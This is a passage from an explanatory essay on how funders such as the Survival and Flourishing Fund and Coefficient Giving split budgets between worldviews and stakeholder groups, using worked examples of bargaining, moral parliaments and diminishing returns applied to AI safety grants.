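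The participants' sharpest published complaints are about individual grants. Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant, and at least two of them did so for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company that was due to receive $667,000. At least one disendorsed a $30,000 grant to Zig Zag Technology. In the 2023 round, nobody disendorsed a grant. Unlike the minority veto in the previous section, a disendorsement does not block the grant. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is wasted money, but less so if a recommender thinks a project would do harm, because one enthusiastic recommender can still get it funded over everyone else's objections.

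The process also protects a view only if at least one judge holds it. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which it said were meant for work that might not have found support before. SFF expected to distribute $2–4 million in each of these new rounds and $20–40 million across the whole 2026 programme.

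### Splitting the budget between worldviews

Coefficient Giving advises donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It divides large budgets between "worldviews", which combine moral values with beliefs about facts and about what counts as good evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four:

- Global health and wellbeing, which favours measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people.
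- Global catastrophic risk, which tries to prevent unlikely but extreme disasters.
- Scientific and technological progress, which looks for improvements that build on one another.
- An animal-inclusive worldview, which also counts the welfare of animals.

Each worldview's share goes to whatever does the most good by that worldview's standards. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, argued against the alternative of scoring every grant on one scale.

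The argument rests on a problem with units. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that helping 100 chickens is as good as helping one person, and a 50% chance that chickens don't matter at all. If the unit of value is helping one person, a chicken is worth either 0.01 or 0, which averages 0.005. Helping 200 chickens is as good as helping one person, so work on factory farms looks cost-effective. If the unit is helping one chicken, a person is worth either 100 or an astronomical number. The average is astronomical too, so no realistic number of chickens is worth one person. The funder's beliefs are the same in both cases, but changing the unit reverses the conclusion. The regulator's three groups faced the same exchange-rate problem, except that here both views belong to one funder.

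Coefficient Giving also sets out the case against splitting. An investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that one, and philanthropists have even less reason to hedge because a bad bet cannot bankrupt them. It replies that nobody knows which worldview is best, and that more evidence would not settle the matter because the worldviews disagree about what counts as good.

Someone still has to decide how much money each worldview gets. In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of its capital for work judged by its effect on the long-term future, and about 10% for "straightforward charity". It considered collecting estimates from every interested staff member and taking the medians, but left the final decision to the funders. Coefficient Giving now bases each worldview's share on how credible it finds that worldview, and says it has no precise formula.

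The list of worldviews also affects the result. In 2018 the main candidates were one long-term worldview and two near-term ones, one that included animals and one that didn't. Scientific research had its own money for practical reasons and has since become a worldview. *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* supports the general approach but argues that the usual three-way list fails to justify large grants to ordinary global health charities, given the competition from both animal welfare and the long-term future. It proposes redrawing the worldviews while keeping roughly the same grants. That may produce a better theory, but a group that got a small share could fairly object to a list drawn up to fit the existing budget.

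### How far worldviews govern AI grants

The split affects how much money AI safety gets but has little effect on which AI projects get it. Coefficient Giving applies the idea to large sums across causes, not to single grants. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", although nearly every fund had a bigger budget for 2026.

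Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports funding for technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Funding for other worldviews has also grown. Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) puts the total for global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell at $4.5 billion over three years, including $1 billion in 2026.

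Coefficient Giving relies on staff judgement to choose grants within AI. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, whereas an S-process round takes six to eight months. Having fewer judges speeds up grants, but an applicant who fails to convince them is less likely to find an enthusiast elsewhere in the organization.

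Coefficient Giving spreads its AI money across different forecasts. One team plans for AI that transforms society within a few years, while the others work by theme and hedge between faster and slower progress. But it doesn't divide that money among different values, such as those of the hypothetical regulator's stakeholders. Security officials' concerns about catastrophic misuse fit the catastrophic-risk worldview well, but there is no separate worldview for consumer advocates worried about wrongful automated decisions or labour representatives worried about concentrated power.

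A bigger share wouldn't necessarily lead to more AI grants either, since the head of the programme says the main constraint is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions usually go unspent for another year.

### When splitting leaves everyone worse off

Suppose a funder gives a third of its budget to each of the regulator's three groups. Security officials spend their share on testing, consumer advocates on redress, and labour representatives on competition and worker protection. Assume that a score of zero now means no benefit, and that a third of the money produces a third of the benefit.

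The officials get a third of 70 from testing, a third of 45 from redress and a third of 35 from competition and worker protection, which adds up to 50. The other two groups also get 50, whereas any group would get only 35 if the whole budget went to its last choice.

But spending the whole budget on incident reporting, the compromise intervention, would give every group 60 points. Splitting the budget protects each group from the worst result but gives each one 10 points less.

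The three groups are unlikely to all fund incident reporting without an agreement. If they did, the officials could raise their total from 60 to 63.3 by moving their third of the money back to testing. The consumer advocates would fall to 51.7 and the labour representatives to 55. Each group has the same incentive to move its share, and if all three do, their totals return to 50. The funder therefore needs to make any deal binding, for example by releasing the money only for the plan the groups have signed.

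The deal depends on the size of each group's share. If the officials controlled more than two thirds of the budget and the other groups divided the rest equally, the officials would get more than 60 just by funding testing, so they would have no reason to compromise.

### Parliaments and bargaining

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed a way for one person to decide what to do when unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be correct. The delegates can make deals before they vote. To stop a theory with 51% of the seats from ignoring the rest, Bostrom suggested having the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

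If the regulator's three groups, with a third of the seats each, all voted for their favourites, each group would expect 50 from such a lottery, the same as it gets from splitting the money. All three would therefore prefer to agree on incident reporting.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has turned the idea into an online tool. Users choose worldviews, give each a share of the seats, and see how different rules, including voting and bargaining, would divide a budget between charitable projects. (SFF's 2025 round recommended $166,000 for the team behind it, all from the Freedom Track.) Comparing rules is useful because they can lead to different choices. If the three groups are entered as worldviews, adding up their scores selects incident reporting, but counting their first choices does not.

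Bargaining also leads to incident reporting. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over what each side would get without a deal. Here each group gets 50 without a deal and gains 10 from incident reporting, so the product is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. No other division of the money gives a larger product. Incident reporting scores a total of 180 across the three groups and every other intervention scores 150, so the gains can't add up to more than 30, and three gains that add up to 30 have the largest product when each is 10.

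Under Nash's rule, unlike averaging, the choice doesn't depend on the scale each group uses for its scores. If the consumer advocates scored out of 200 instead of 100, every product would double and the choice would stay the same. The funder therefore doesn't have to claim that a point for one group is worth a point for another. But the funder does have to decide what happens if talks fail, and a group that would do well without a deal can hold out for more.

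Funders can also arrange trades between worldviews when no single project suits them all. Open Philanthropy gave a hypothetical case in which ordinary charity for humans buys a year of better life for $500, until a rare opportunity offers 2 million such years for $1 million. If a funder used a single scale that valued a year of better life for a chicken at 0.5% of one for a human, work for caged hens would still be 2.5 times as cost-effective as the rare opportunity, which would therefore get nothing.

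Suppose instead that humans and animals have separate budgets, and the human budget has already run out. It could borrow $1 million from the animal budget and repay $2 million the next year. At the ordinary price, the repayment would have bought 4,000 years of better human life, far fewer than the 2 million years gained from the loan. The animal budget doubles its money, so the loan is good by both standards. Karnofsky had such deals in mind when suggesting that funders might treat worldviews as agents who can make agreements. In practice the same staff would probably negotiate for both sides and would have to guess what each worldview would accept.

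### Diminishing returns

The example assumes that the last dollar spent on an intervention does as much good as the first. Usually it does less, because funders take the best opportunities first. Coefficient Giving uses this as a second argument for splitting money between worldviews, which would hold even if all values could be measured on a single scale. A funder that puts everything into one worldview ends up funding that worldview's weaker projects while strong projects under other worldviews go unfunded.

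Suppose it takes four times the money to double an intervention's benefit, and an intervention that gets the full budget still earns its full score. A third of the budget then buys about 58% of the full benefit. The table shows how much each group values four ways of dividing the budget.

| Division of the budget | Proportional returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on incident reporting | 60 | 60 |
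| A third on each group's favourite | 50 | 87 |
| Each group spends where it thinks its next dollar does most good | 50 | 104 |
| Best plan that treats the groups equally | 60 | 105 |

With diminishing returns, an equal three-way split beats the compromise whenever a third of the budget buys more than 40% of an intervention's full benefit.

The groups also come close to the best plan without a deal. The officials fund testing until they think another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for incident reporting, then split the rest of their money between the two. The other groups do the same with their own favourites. About 20% of the budget goes to incident reporting and 27% to each group's favourite. Bargaining would raise the share for incident reporting to 32%, but each group would gain only about one point, compared with 10 under proportional returns.

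The S-process works in much the same way, since it allocates money according to the value of the next dollar. But the figures are based on the assumption that the benefits of different interventions add up. If injured people need incident reports as evidence to claim redress, funding redress will achieve little until someone funds the reports, so the groups have more reason to plan together.

### Weights, small grants and exaggeration

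Budget shares are themselves weights, which is one objection to dividing a budget, and the Fairness Track's 5% shows how much they can matter. But a share of money is easier to understand than a weight on a criterion, and a group with a small share still gets to fund something. The funder also doesn't need a common unit for wrongful arrests and deaths. It must, however, be able to justify each share to the group with the smallest one. It should publish the shares in advance and explain any large departure, as when a track expected to direct $2–4 million directs $14 million.

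Splitting can also produce grants too small to use. The 2023 S-process recommendations included $1,000 of Tallinn's money for the Oxford China Policy Lab and $5,000 for GovAI. Some of these grants are more useful than they look, because grantees combine them with money from elsewhere. The Oxford lab got $252,000 from another funder in the same round, and the $7,000 GovAI received from the Freedom Track in 2025 was part of a $756,000 total.

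Splitting a budget can waste money when a project needs a minimum amount to work at all. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2018 that being a major funder in some policy areas might take about $20 million a year. A recommender whose estimates of the value of each extra dollar start high and only fall can't describe such a project, because its first dollars achieve nothing. If testing, redress, and competition and worker protection each needed half the budget to have any effect, giving each a third would waste all of it. The funder could set a minimum grant or let the groups take turns with the whole budget. Over three years, taking turns would give each group 150 points, the same as three years of equal splits if returns were proportional to spending.

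Recommenders might also exaggerate, but with fixed shares this achieves less than it does when a regulator averages weights. If the enthusiast in the first example multiplied every estimate by ten, lab E would still get $1 million, because the software compares the enthusiast's estimates only with one another. Exaggeration helps a recommender if it persuades the funder to defer to them more.

Recommenders can gain by understating a grant's value even when their shares of the money are fixed. Suppose two recommenders have $1 million each. Their first choice is the same lab, which needs $1 million, and each has a different second choice that could also use $1 million. If both are honest, they split the cost of the lab and each gives $500,000 to their second choice. If one pretends to think the lab is worthless, the other pays for all of it, and the pretender's second choice gets the full $1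 million. If both pretend, the lab gets nothing.

Discussion makes this harder, because a recommender who rates a strong lab at zero has to defend the rating to colleagues who know the field. SFF also lets recommenders publish their own estimates if they protect applicants' privacy and the identities of anonymous colleagues. But publishing is optional, and three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous, so a rejected applicant may not be able to find out who rated it or why.
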